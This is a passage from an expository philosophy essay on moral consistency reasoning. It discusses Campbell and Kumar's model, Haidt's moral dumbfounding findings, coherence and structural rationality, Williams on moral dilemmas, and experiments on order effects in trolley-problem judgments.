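2. The person notices, by deliberate thought, that the cases are similar but the responses differ. They may suggest a difference that would explain this, such as distance, and check whether distance matters to them intuitively.
3. If distance does not seem to matter, the person feels the inconsistency and wants to resolve it.
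4. The person either revises the less tenable of the two responses, which ends the process, or proposes another morally relevant difference.
5. If the person has proposed another difference, they test it on a new case, and the process starts again.

Singer expected his readers to revise their view of the famine. But some critics pointed to another difference, that only the passer-by can save the drowning child while many people could save the starving one. Singer responded by imagining several other people standing around the pond and doing nothing. As May and Kumar describe the case, most of us would still feel guilty at the thought of not helping, so the mere presence of others who could help does not explain why the famine seems different.

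Like a controlled experiment, the test adds the supposed difference to the base case and changes nothing else. If the person's response to the base case stays the same, they can no longer use that difference to justify responding differently to the target case.

A critic can always propose another difference between the cases, and the next test may not support Singer's conclusion. For example, a donor who has saved one starving child can save another the next day, and so on until the money runs out, whereas the passer-by has to ruin only one suit. To test whether this difference matters, one could imagine a pond with a new child drowning in it every morning. Some people will insist that the passer-by must wade in every time, but others will start to feel there is a limit and conclude that the same limit applies to giving. The model fits both outcomes equally well because it describes how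 people reason, without specifying what they must conclude.

People can also leave an inconsistency unresolved. In a passage that Rehren and Blunden quote, Campbell and Kumar say that people who accept an inconsistency "give up any semblance of having a good reason" for either response. Many people seem willing to accept that. In the experiment described in *Fallible but improvable*, many inconsistencies remained after participants reconsidered their answers, including some they had openly recognised.

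Emotion produces most of the initial responses, and at step 3 it motivates the person to do something about the conflict. Paulo says that the person really understands the inconsistency only at that point. Emotion also determines the results of the tests. Deliberate thought can suggest that distance or bystanders might matter, but the person finds out whether they do by noticing whether the guilt fades. The process is therefore only as good as the person's feelings. If distance makes someone feel less obliged, then under the model, that person can treat distance as morally relevant, and the inconsistency disappears at step 2.

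On Campbell and Kumar's view, repeated consistency reasoning gradually changes people's intuitions, and their beliefs then follow. They do not claim that going through these steps once transforms anybody. A person who has often thought about the pond may eventually feel uneasy about an expensive purchase without going through the argument again.

### Why people mind being inconsistent

Campbell and Kumar assume that people want to resolve inconsistencies once they feel them, both to keep their sense of their own integrity and to keep other people's trust.

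Campbell and Kumar write that not caring about consistency would "undermine one's credibility as a moral agent" and one's trustworthiness as a parent. In Marius's family, a mother who expected strangers to risk their lives for her son but would not do the same for their sons would have had to explain herself. Paulo reports their view that people automatically disapprove of others' moral inconsistencies. He adds that unreliability is especially damaging in groups whose members depend on each other and must coordinate.

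The strength of the social motive depends on whom the group counts as one of its own. Baalsrud was a fellow Norwegian at a time when that mattered greatly. Paulo suggests that if the family and their neighbours had regarded him as an outsider, they might not have been troubled by treating him worse than Marius. But he points out that Marius could then have asked whether it was right to treat Baalsrud as an outsider, and the same kind of reasoning would have started again.

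These motives can also lead people to deceive themselves. May and Kumar describe experiments in which participants had to assign a rewarding task either to themselves or to a stranger. Many chose a fair method, such as tossing a coin, when they had to choose in public. When they could toss the coin in private, around 90 percent gave themselves the rewarding task, far more than chance would produce. Those who tossed the coin and ignored the result also rated their decision as more moral than those who took the task without tossing rated theirs. They evidently wanted to see themselves as fair without giving up the reward. Someone who wants to feel consistent can likewise invent a difference between two cases instead of revising either judgment. Step 5 offers some protection, because the invented difference must also hold up in a new case, but people who test their own excuses in private may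 not test them very hard.

### Principles and analogies

Rawls's reflective equilibrium also resolves moral inconsistencies, but one side of the conflict is a principle. May and Kumar give the example of someone who believes that rational adults may make any exchange they freely agree to, and is then outraged by a seller who charges inflated prices for food after a natural disaster. This person must give up the principle, amend it, or override the outrage. Marius's mother had conflicting responses to two cases and no stated principle to amend, so she could resolve the conflict without deciding what families in general owe to fugitives.

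She may still have been following a principle she could not have put into words. May and Kumar describe an experiment in which people's judgments of harm depended on whether it came from an action or an omission, whether someone intended it or merely foresaw it, and whether it involved physical contact. Participants could not always identify these factors. Campbell and Kumar claim only that people can find or remove an inconsistency without stating a principle.

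People can also use the pond case in either kind of reasoning. In 1972 Singer stated a principle, roughly that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Anyone who accepts the principle can apply it directly to the famine. Someone who finds it too demanding, or who distrusts principles, may still be unable to explain why the two children should be treated differently. Philosophers often argue from cases partly because, as Paulo says, cases can appeal to people who would not listen to an argument that started from a rival theory.

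Consistency reasoning looks even more like reasoning by analogy. Paulo illustrates analogy with an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a man whose German shepherd is gentle with children assumes that the next German shepherd he meets will be gentle too. Campbell and Kumar argue that consistency reasoning is different because only morally relevant similarities count, whereas in an analogy any similarity between two cases makes it more likely that what holds of one holds of the other. They also suggest that people are much better at detecting inconsistencies about morality than about other subjects, but nobody has yet established this.

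Paulo is not convinced that this is what separates consistency reasoning from analogy. A muddy pond in a park has almost nothing in common with a famine except that a child will die unless someone helps, and a careful analogy between them would also ignore everything else. He thinks the important difference is that people can use analogies to work out what to do, but can use consistency reasoning only to rule out actions or beliefs. He compares analogy to the Golden Rule, which prescribes how to treat others, and consistency reasoning to Kant's categorical imperative, which he reads as a test for excluding some ways of acting.

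That contrast is less sharp when there are only two options. Once Marius's mother had ruled out surrendering Baalsrud, she knew the family had to protect him. The contrast matters more when a person has many options. Someone who decides that it is wrong to ignore the famine still has to work out how much to give, which the comparison with the pond does not settle.

### Haidt's challenge

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that reasoning causes many moral judgments. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he tells a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling together in France. They decide to make love once, to see what it is like. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They both enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer.

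Most people who hear this story immediately say that what Julie and Mark did was wrong, and then start looking for reasons. Haidt draws here on Björklund, Haidt and Murphy's *Moral dumbfounding* (2000). People mention the dangers of inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest that the siblings will suffer emotionally, though the story rules this out. Eventually many admit that they cannot explain their verdict but still insist that it is right.

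According to Haidt, an intuition causes the judgment, and the reasoning comes afterwards, when somebody asks for a justification. He thinks people then look for arguments that support their judgment rather than for the truth. He cites an earlier study in which he and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning the toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, but usually still called the acts wrong. How much the acts would bother them predicted their judgments better than what they said about harm.

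Haidt applies the same idea to abortion. People who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and he argues that this correlation fits two explanations equally well: the belief may lead them to oppose it, or they may first feel that it is wrong and then adopt a belief about when life begins that supports the feeling. If people generally choose reasons to fit their feelings, the differences they propose at step 4 may often be excuses for keeping a response they were never going to give up.

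Haidt claims only that moral reasoning is "rarely the direct cause" of moral judgment. He allows that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment or change their minds through private reflection. He also presented his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of the evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment.

He also thinks people can change each other's moral judgments by giving them new intuitions, so he could accept most of the story about Baalsrud. On his account, Marius's question worked because it made his mother imagine losing him, and that feeling carried over to the young man in her house. Campbell and Kumar would add that the feeling carried over because she saw the two cases as alike. If vivid sympathy alone changed her mind, a moving story about Marius would have helped Baalsrud whether or not the cases were similar. But if she was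 reasoning about consistency, a relevant difference that she sincerely accepted should have stopped her from changing her mind. We cannot tell from the story which explanation is right.

Some people do not mind being unable to give reasons for a moral judgment. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that some participants were puzzled and flustered, but that others were what his student Scott Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded". These participants said with complete poise that they could not explain their judgment and that the act was just wrong. Having no reason for a judgment is different from having two judgments that conflict, but people who are this comfortable with the first may not be much troubled by the second, so for them the process could stop before step 3.

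### May and Kumar's reply

May and Kumar reply that people who cannot state a reason for a judgment may still have reached it by unconscious reasoning. They define reasoning as forming new beliefs on the basis of existing ones, and much of that is unconscious. Haidt's definition requires at least a few conscious steps, so he and they disagree here partly about what "reasoning" means.

May and Kumar also doubt that the participants had no reasons. A person who ate a family pet would normally upset anyone who loved it, so it is reasonable to assume that the act does harm. People will naturally be lost for words when an experimenter insists that this case is an exception. May and Kumar rely on work by Edward Royzman and others, including *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), which quotes Haidt's definition of dumbfounding as the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance" of a moral judgment without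 supporting reasons. Participants who do not believe that Julie and Mark were unharmed have a supporting reason, so they are not dumbfounded by that definition.

*Reasons or Rationalisations* describes a test of this reply. If people condemn Julie and Mark because of a risk of harm, they should apply the same reason to other situations. The researchers asked participants three questions about this and found that few of them applied, stated and endorsed the reason consistently, so they concluded that there was still evidence of dumbfounding. The questions were in effect a consistency challenge, used to find out whether people meant what they said about harm. But someone can have a reason and apply it carelessly, a failing that consistency reasoning would correct. The result therefore weakens the appeal to harm but doesn't show that harm played no part.

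May and Kumar's most useful evidence shows that conscious thought sometimes changes moral judgments. In one set of experiments, the strength of an argument and the time people had to consider it affected their answers to moral dilemmas. People who read an evolutionary explanation of why humans find incest repellent became more willing to accept a case like Julie and Mark's. May and Kumar have seen similar changes in their own classes. Many students react to the story with disgust, but some of them also believe that sex between consenting adults is always permissible. After thinking about the conflict, these students conclude that Julie and Mark may have done nothing wrong.

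This evidence helps Campbell and Kumar more than the point about unconscious reasoning does, since in their model people notice inconsistencies by conscious thought. It also suggests a way to reconcile their view with Haidt's. Haidt's participants heard one story at a time, and a questioner rebutted their reasons. Nobody showed them a second case that they approved of and could not morally distinguish from the first. Moral judgments may mostly begin as intuitions, as Haidt says, and people may still revise some of them when they face such a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly presents Campbell and Kumar's view as a more optimistic response to the conflicts between fast and slow thinking.

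It is less clear how often people do this. Rehren and Blunden could find only three papers that Campbell and Kumar cite as showing that consistency reasoning changes moral opinions, all about how the order of trolley dilemmas affects people's answers. Campbell and Kumar themselves call their empirical support tentative.

### Problems that do not come in pairs

Paulo accepts the model as largely correct for similar cases but thinks much moral reasoning is about something else. Moral problems usually come one at a time. Marius's mother had only one case to think about until he brought up the family in Oslo. Finding a useful comparison takes imagination and some idea of which features matter, and the model does not explain where these come from.

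Some hard choices involve no inconsistency. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who could stay to look after his mother or leave to join the Free French forces, but not both. His two responses were both appropriate, and they were not practically inconsistent, because caring for a mother and fighting an occupation are not similar cases. Paulo says that the student's distress came from his circumstances, while the distress of inconsistency comes from the person's own attitudes. Revising one of his attitudes would not have made the student more consistent. Campbell and Kumar discuss such conflicts at one point, but Paulo argues that these do not fit their own definition.

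The model also stops once the person has resolved the inconsistency. Marius's mother knows what to do about Baalsrud, but she has no rule for the next fugitive. To remedy this, Paulo proposes what he calls Consistency Reasoning Casuistry. Casuistry settles moral questions by reference to earlier cases, and Paulo models his version on the common law, in which judges' past decisions guide later ones. A person describes the case, states the moral question it raises, reasons about the question, and answers it with a tentative rule, which yields a verdict. People can often apply the rule to later, similar cases without making a new comparison, though consistency reasoning remains useful for checking whether the cases really are alike.

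For the Baalsrud case, Paulo suggests roughly this rule: a family may put itself at risk when this is necessary to help someone in unprovoked danger, provided there is a considerable chance of helping without sacrificing the family. Marius's mother never mentioned that last condition. In Campbell's telling, the family felt bound to help despite enormous risks. Many rules would fit the mother's verdict, some more cautious than others, and her comparison with the family in Oslo does not determine which one is right. This is a drawback of Paulo's extension, since people who agree about a case may disagree about the rule.

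Rules also need to change when they do not fit a new case. Paulo borrows a legal technique called distinguishing, in which a judge narrows an old rule instead of abandoning it. He follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who requires that the new rule be the old rule with a further condition added, and that it still justify the decision in the original case. Sartre's student could narrow his duty to his mother by adding "unless the country is under occupation", or narrow his duty to his country by adding "unless a parent would be left alone". Either change could meet Raz's requirements, and Paulo admits that they do not solve the dilemma by themselves. He proposes using analogies to find possible rules and consistency reasoning to test them. The student might ask himself, much as Marius asked his mother, what he would want a friend in the same position to do, though he could easily be just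 as torn about the friend.

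## Which judgment should give way?

A consistency challenge shows people that they must change something, but not what to change. The pork buyer condemns making dogs suffer for their meat, accepts pork, and sees no morally relevant difference between the two. Hardly anyone gives up the rule that like cases should be judged alike, so in practice the buyer has four options.

One option is to condemn eating pork, as Norcross and Singer hope. This judgment will probably extend beyond pigs, since the friend can ask the same question about chickens.

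The buyer could instead accept making dogs suffer for their meat. To be consistent, the buyer would then have to stop objecting to a factory farm full of dogs, and probably to what Fred does in his basement too. Being willing to eat a dog that had lived well and died painlessly would not be enough.

Finding a morally relevant difference would let the buyer keep both verdicts. If the buyer can't find one, they can still keep both and admit they have no reason for judging the cases differently, or they can suspend judgment. Suspending judgment removes the contradiction, but the buyer still has to decide what to eat.

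Inconsistencies about ordinary facts have the same structure. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* describes someone who believes that they are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that they have overcooked the eggs. This person can also drop any of the three beliefs, but they can at least look in the pan to settle whether the eggs are overcooked, whereas the buyer has no check that simple.

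### How much confidence has to go

People are surer of some moral opinions than of others. Suppose the buyer is 95 percent confident that making dogs suffer for their meat is wrong, 80 percent confident that dogs and pigs do not differ in any relevant way, and 60 percent confident that pork is fine. If the buyer is also certain that like cases deserve like verdicts, at most two of these three statements can be true. The sum of their probabilities is the number of statements the buyer should expect to be true on average, so it cannot be more than 2. But 0.95 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.35, so the buyer has to lower the three probabilities by a total of at least 0.35.

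| Where the buyer takes the 0.35 from | Hurting dogs is wrong | No relevant difference | Pork is fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| All from the verdict on pork | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| All from "no relevant difference" | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| All from the verdict on dogs | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| From all three, in proportion to doubt | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the buyer starts from doubts of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.65. The doubts have to add up to at least 1, because at least one of the statements is false, so the buyer divides each one by 0.65.

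Every row after the first is coherent (the last adds up to 2 before rounding), but the rows lead to very different opinions. If the buyer lowers only their confidence in the verdict on pork, they will think pork is three times as likely to be wrong as to be fine. If they lower only their confidence in "no relevant difference", they will think a difference probably exists, perhaps without being able to name one. If they lower only their confidence in the verdict on dogs, they will still think each of the three statements is more likely true than false, even though the three cannot all be true.

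A more systematic method is to treat the three opinions as independent and rule out only the combination in which all of them are true. The probabilities then become 0.91, 0.63 and 0.26. They add up to less than 2 because this method allows more than one opinion to be false. Like sharing out the loss in proportion to doubt, it most lowers the probability of the verdict on pork, which the buyer was least sure of. But the opinions are probably not independent, since what people think about pigs depends partly on what they think about dogs.

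What to do depends on how serious a wrong would be as well as how probable it is. Even before the friend's question, the buyer thought there was a 40 percent chance that eating pork was wrong. If eating it would be seriously wrong, that chance may already be reason enough to eat something else.

### Ways of choosing

In Campbell and Kumar's model, people revise whichever response is less tenable, so they need some way to tell which that is. The simplest way is to keep the judgment they are surest of. Marius's mother did this when she kept her verdict about her son and gave up her verdict about Baalsrud. Paulo quotes two philosophers who also give intuitions great weight. Jeff McMahan presumes that deep and widespread intuitions are reliable, and does not abandon them lightly. Frances Kamm advises people not to dismiss a judgment about a case just because it conflicts with a plausible principle,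 since another principle may fit all of their judgments. In experiments, some people have also dropped a principle to keep a verdict.

By this standard the buyer should give up the verdict on pork. But people can be very sure of something false, as Polus presumably was when he held that tyrants are happy. This is a weakness in the standard, and Vlastos's later account of Socrates shares it. People may also be surest of the opinions that nobody has ever asked them to defend.

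Another approach is to discount intuitions that come from a suspect source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people's responses to imaginary cases depend heavily on arbitrary details such as the order of presentation, and that even professional philosophers are prone to this. A verdict that changes with the order deserves less weight. The buyer's verdict on pork is suspect because the buyer likes pork. But the verdict on dogs may come from having grown up with a dog, and a buyer who discounts both will have few intuitions left to reason from.

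I think a taste for bacon is a more suspect origin for a moral judgment than affection for a dog. A taste for bacon would make eating pork seem acceptable whether or not it was. Affection for a dog also affects people's judgment, but partly by making them notice that the dog can suffer, which they could also have noticed about pigs.

People with a personal stake in a judgment can still judge correctly. Marius's mother had a stake in both of her judgments, because she feared for her family and loved her son. Rawls's rule against judgments made with a personal stake seems to exclude both, yet most readers of the story probably think that her love for her son led her to the right answer.

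People can also test their responses on new cases. Suppose the buyer says that humans owe dogs special protection because they bred them as companions. The friend might ask about wolves in Fred's basement. Nobody bred wolves for company, so if the buyer is just as horrified, companionship is not what makes the cruelty wrong. The friend could also ask about a breed of dog that farmers developed only for meat, or about a pet pig. Many people would object to cruelty in all these cases. To keep their verdict on farmed pigs, they would have to treat it as an exception, which is some evidence that they should give it up. Someone who feels nothing for wolves will get a different result.

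### Distinctions and excuses

People can nearly always find some difference between two cases, so it matters whether a proposed difference is a real reason or an excuse. The best evidence is whether the person applies it even when that is inconvenient. Someone who buys bacon but sincerely believes that companion animals deserve protection should object when a neighbour mistreats a pet pig, even if objecting spoils a friendship. If they mention companionship only when somebody questions their buying bacon, it is probably an excuse.

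It also helps to ask whether the person would accept the same reason from someone else. Marius's mother, for example, would not have accepted an appeal to danger if the family in Oslo had made it.

A difference can be real but too small to justify what people use it for. Perhaps humans owe something extra to dogs. That might be a reason to rescue a dog from a burning barn before a pig, but it is hardly a reason to ignore the pig's suffering. The buyer needs a difference large enough to make the same treatment horrifying for a dog and acceptable for a pig.

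When the person thought of the difference matters less. People often work out their reasons only when somebody asks for them, and a convenient reason can still be a good one. Wanting to keep their own money may have led some of Singer's critics to point out that other people could help too, but their point still deserved an answer.

### Coherent but bad views

All of these tests rely on the person's own judgments, so someone whose judgments are bad enough can pass them all. A man who does not care about any animal's suffering can answer questions about dogs, wolves and pigs without contradicting himself. The friend's question can reveal an inconsistency in the pork buyer's views only because the buyer cares about dogs.

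The same is true of beliefs in general. Philosophers distinguish structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together, from substantive rationality, which is responding to the reasons one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* gives the example that people who call belief in astrology irrational seem to mean that the evidence is strongly against it. They need not think that everyone who believes in it is incoherent.

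Paulo says that if a family did not see Baalsrud as "one of us", Marius could have questioned that attitude too. He might have asked what his mother would want a Swedish family to do if he collapsed at their door. If she would want them to take him in, she cannot think that being a foreigner is a good enough reason to turn someone away.

But she could reply that the Swedes would owe him nothing. If she meant it, Marius would have no more comparisons to offer, at least on this point. Few mothers would mean it, because they love their sons, but consistency does not require that love. A sufficiently devoted nationalist might mean it. Paulo's answer therefore works only for people who already have some humane reaction that conflicts with their prejudice.

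The best reply to the objection is that most people do have many such reactions. A cruel view has to fit with a person's responses to many cases, and each new case is another chance to find a conflict. Davidson's argument that false beliefs tend to clash with the true ones around them gives this reply some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can also reject a moral theory because, on reflection, they cannot accept its implications for particular cases.

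People cannot always correct their views by comparing them with what most others think, either. Brand Ballard (2003) notes in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium* that medical ethicists often assume that common morality is largely consistent. He concludes that if it is not, people who use reflective equilibrium properly may have to be more willing to revise ordinary moral opinion than medical ethicists admit.

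### Is there any reason to be coherent?

If coherent views can be so bad, coherence may not matter in itself. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks it doesn't. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, he calls it a myth that there are requirements "of formal coherence as such", which would demand only that our beliefs and intentions fit together.

Kolodny could still think that the friend did well to ask about dogs and pigs. The buyer learns from the question that at least one belief is false, which is a reason to look for the mistake. The buyer then has to consider what pigs feel and what people owe to dogs. Once the buyer is right about both, a separate rule of consistency adds nothing. A buyer who became consistent by ceasing to care about dogs would not have gained anything.

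Arithmetic gives Kolodny some further support. If three statements cannot all be true, a person's average confidence in them cannot exceed two thirds. For a hundred such statements, the limit is 99 percent. So someone with a hundred carefully considered moral opinions can be almost certain of each one and still know that at least one is wrong. It would be silly to drop one at random just to make the set consistent. A consistency challenge has much more force when it involves only three or four statements, because at least one of them must be fairly doubtful.

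Alex Worsnip thinks that coherence is a kind of rationality separate from responding to reasons, and that people should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when they deliberate. On this view, the buyer should not even consider keeping all of the conflicting beliefs, and can use reasons about dogs and pigs to help choose among the remaining options. A follower of Kolodny might answer that the combination is off-limits only because one of its beliefs has to be false. But that does not explain what is wrong with incoherent intentions, which are neither true nor false. The same problem arises for the feelings in Campbell and Kumar's practical inconsistency.

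Philosophers who accept that coherence is a requirement disagree about whether it matters how one becomes coherent. Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, uses the example of a smoker who believes he ought to quit but does not intend to. He could become coherent by deciding to quit, or by persuading himself that smoking is fine. Wide-scope theorists hold that any move from incoherence to coherence is structurally rational, while narrow-scope theorists hold that how one gets there sometimes matters. Demircioglu argues that both claims are true. Wide-scope theorists can still criticise the smoker who persuades himself that smoking is fine, but only for ignoring the evidence that smoking harms his lungs.

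*Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* suggests that coherence may have little importance on its own but matter in combination with other things, such as responding to evidence. This seems about right for moral arguments. Daoust (2020) observes that it may be easy to show that people ought to have some consistent combinations of beliefs, but that an argument covering all of them has proved hard to find. Such an argument would also have to recommend the consistency of the man who cares about no animals.

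### Conflicts worth keeping

So far the aim has been to remove the conflict. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965, reprinted in *Problems of the Self*), the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that people cannot always do this, and that trying to can misrepresent their situation.

Williams compares conflicts between beliefs with conflicts between desires. Suppose a man believes that a politician became a minister in October 1964 and that the politician is a Conservative. When he learns that none of the new ministers was a Conservative, he becomes less sure of at least one of these beliefs, and once he decides which is false, he no longer holds it. Now suppose he wants a drink from across the room but is lazy and wants to stay in his chair. Discovering that he cannot satisfy both desires does not weaken either of them. If he stays in his chair, he may well go on wanting the drink.

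Williams thinks moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires. Someone who breaks a promise for something more important may be sure they did the right thing, but still regret it and try to make it up to the other person. In Greek legend, King Agamemnon has to sacrifice his daughter before a goddess will let his fleet sail for Troy. Williams says that even if Agamemnon decides his duty as a commander comes first, he may lie awake afterwards, "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* calls "regret" too cool a word for this and "anguish" a better one.

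Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why people should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. In the promise case, one explanation is that the other person is still worse off and deserves an apology. It is harder to give an explanation that covers every defeated reason.

Many philosophers have thought that genuine moral dilemmas, in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, involve a contradiction. Williams sets out an argument for this:

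1. Agamemnon ought to lead the expedition.
2. He ought to spare his daughter.
3. He cannot do both.
4. If he ought to do each of two things, then he ought to do both (the agglomeration principle).
5. If he ought to do something, then he can do it.

Statements 1, 2 and 4 imply that he ought to do both, while 3 and 5 imply that this is not so. Williams avoids the contradiction by giving up the agglomeration principle. He points out that similar principles fail elsewhere. For example, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both.

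Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, replies that people need the agglomeration principle for ordinary reasoning. Suppose the law requires Smith to fight in the army or do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He should conclude that he ought to do alternative service, but in standard systems he can reach this conclusion only by combining his two obligations. Beirlaen proposes that people may combine obligations only when they can fulfil both. This allows Smith to combine his obligations but not Agamemnon, who cannot fulfil both of his.

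Even this does not remove every threat of contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives a second argument that does not use agglomeration. Its first premise is that if people ought to do something, they also ought to do whatever it makes unavoidable. Agamemnon ought to lead the expedition but cannot do so without killing his daughter, so he ought to kill her. But he also ought not to kill her, and the second premise is that nobody can have a duty both to do something and not to do it. People who believe in dilemmas commonly reject the first premise. Their opponents reply that both premises are basic truths about obligation, so there cannot be any genuine dilemmas.

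In 1980, the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey them all in every circumstance. Two promises to be in different places at seven o'clock conflict only because they are for the same time, so the conflict doesn't make the rule about keeping promises inconsistent. She also thought that dilemmas give people a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer arise.

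McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, accepts Marcus's definition but doubts that it is any comfort to people in a dilemma. A defence lawyer has a duty to keep a client's secrets and a duty to be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. She could fulfil both if clients never lied under oath, but this does not help her decide what to do with a client who has. McConnell thinks such theories trouble people because they recommend incompatible actions.

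Williams and Marcus offer the pork buyer little help. They defend demands that conflict because of circumstances, but the buyer can easily meet the demands of both animals by leaving both alone. Williams sets aside principles that no one could follow together in any world, such as a duty to avoid all blood sports and a duty to hunt foxes. The buyer may not know what is right, which *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes from a genuine dilemma.

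Marius's mother is in a different position. She had a duty to protect her family as well as a duty to Baalsrud. The comparison with Oslo helped her decide between them, but it did not make the danger to her children less important. If the Germans had found Baalsrud in her house, she could have believed that she was right to shelter him and still felt that she had failed her family.

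## Do people revise their judgments when an inconsistency is in view?

Campbell and Kumar's model predicts that people who respond differently to two cases, and see no relevant difference between them, will often revise one of the responses. Most of the experiments that bear on this prediction had other purposes. They show that judging one case can affect what people think about another, but participants were not asked to go back to two conflicting answers, as they were in a more recent experiment.

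### Which case comes first

Campbell and Kumar say there is "plenty of evidence" that consistency reasoning changes people's moral opinions. They cite order effects, in which people judge the same case differently depending on which case they read before it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups versions of the two trolley dilemmas Greene studied: pushing someone in front of a runaway vehicle (Push) and diverting it towards one person (Switch). Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. Those who read Push first rated Switch about half a point worse, on average, than those who read Switch first.

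*The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that 73 percent of the philosophers gave Push and Switch the same rating if they read Push first, compared with 54 percent if they read Switch first. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 75 and 50 percent.

Campbell and Kumar call consistency reasoning a "natural explanation" for such results. On their account, a person who has just condemned pushing someone to their death reads about the switch, sees no morally relevant difference, and infers that diverting the vehicle must be wrong too. In their model, Push is the base case and Switch is the target case.

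This fits one feature of the results quite well. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) reports earlier findings that order affects judgments only of actions people normally accept, and only when the case comes straight after one in which they reject the action. Reading about the switch first does not make people more willing to push. The verdict against pushing seems to be the firmer one, and in Campbell and Kumar's model the firmer verdict should survive. People who read Switch first might therefore want to take back their approval of diverting the vehicle once they reach Push. But participants rate the cases one after the other, so these experiments do not record whether anyone would like to change an earlier answer.

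Rehren and Blunden are not persuaded, because none of the studies that Campbell and Kumar cite mentions consistency reasoning, and other researchers have offered explanations that don't involve it. Horne, Powell and Spino argued in 2013 that people treat the first case as new evidence and update some beliefs more than others. Wiegmann and Waldmann argued that a salient causal structure carries over from one case to the next. Roughly, reading about the shove draws people's attention to the fact that the action kills someone, and they then attend to the same fact about the switch. A person could do that without caring whether their two answers matched. Rehren and Blunden add that both rival explanations have experimental support, while Campbell and Kumar offer no evidence that favours their own.

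The effects are also small. The average shift of half a point is less than a tenth of the scale, and Campbell and Kumar want to explain much larger changes, such as people ceasing to believe that slavery is just. But the same average could mean that half the participants moved by one point or that one in six moved by three, which is enough to turn mild approval into clear disapproval. The philosophers' answers suggest that, for about one in five of them, the order of the two cases decided whether they judged them equivalent. This estimate is rough because it compares different people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to test the same people more than once, rather than only compare groups, to estimate the size of such effects accurately.

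Rehren and Blunden's remaining objection is that the evidence comes from trolley cases. Campbell and Kumar want to explain how people came to accept greater equality between races and sexes, and it is far from clear that judgments about runaway trolleys work the same way. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find similar order effects with other pairs of cases. In one pair, a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl. In another, someone either snatches away a drowning person's life vest or fails to offer one. The effects are therefore not limited to trolley cases, but these other cases are not much closer to questions of racial equality.

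Campbell and Kumar face a further difficulty even if consistency reasoning explains the order effects. By the end, every participant had read both Push and Switch. Someone who checks whether two cases differ in a morally relevant way should get the same answer whichever they read first. Yet the order affected even the philosophers' opinions about general principles. The doctrine of double effect holds, roughly, that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, so it gives a reason to judge Push more harshly than Switch. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62 percent later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who had read Push first.

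These philosophers may well have been making their opinions fit together, but their conclusions depended partly on the order in which they happened to see the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), found order effects just as large among people who knew the trolley problem, those who said they already had a stable opinion about it, and those who claimed expertise on it.

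### One dilemma against a principle

In the Transplant dilemma, someone can save five dying patients by killing one person for their organs. Almost everybody thinks this would be wrong. Yet most people also agree, often strongly, that in life or death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether judging the dilemma would make people less sure of the principle.

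The researchers recruited 195 people online, who each read and judged six short stories, three of them about moral matters. One group read Transplant last. The control group never read it and finished with a story unrelated to morality. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle and five other statements on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember an exact response and repeat it later. The unrelated stories and statements helped hide what the researchers were studying. About six hours later, 67 people came back, judged four more stories, none of them Transplant, and rated the principle again.

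Among people who returned six hours later, those who had read Transplant agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations right after the stories and 0.59 when they returned. If ratings were roughly bell-shaped, about 79 percent of the control group agreed with the principle more than the average Transplant reader did right after the stories, and about 72 percent did six hours later. The Transplant readers' ratings did not change reliably over the day, which is some evidence that the gruesome story had not merely upset them for a few minutes.

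However, two thirds of the participants did not return, and they may have differed from those who did. Horne and colleagues checked whether the two groups had rated the principle differently in the morning, and found no reliable difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because in three of the four such comparisons across their two experiments, a difference as large as the one they saw would arise by chance only 9 to 14 percent of the time.

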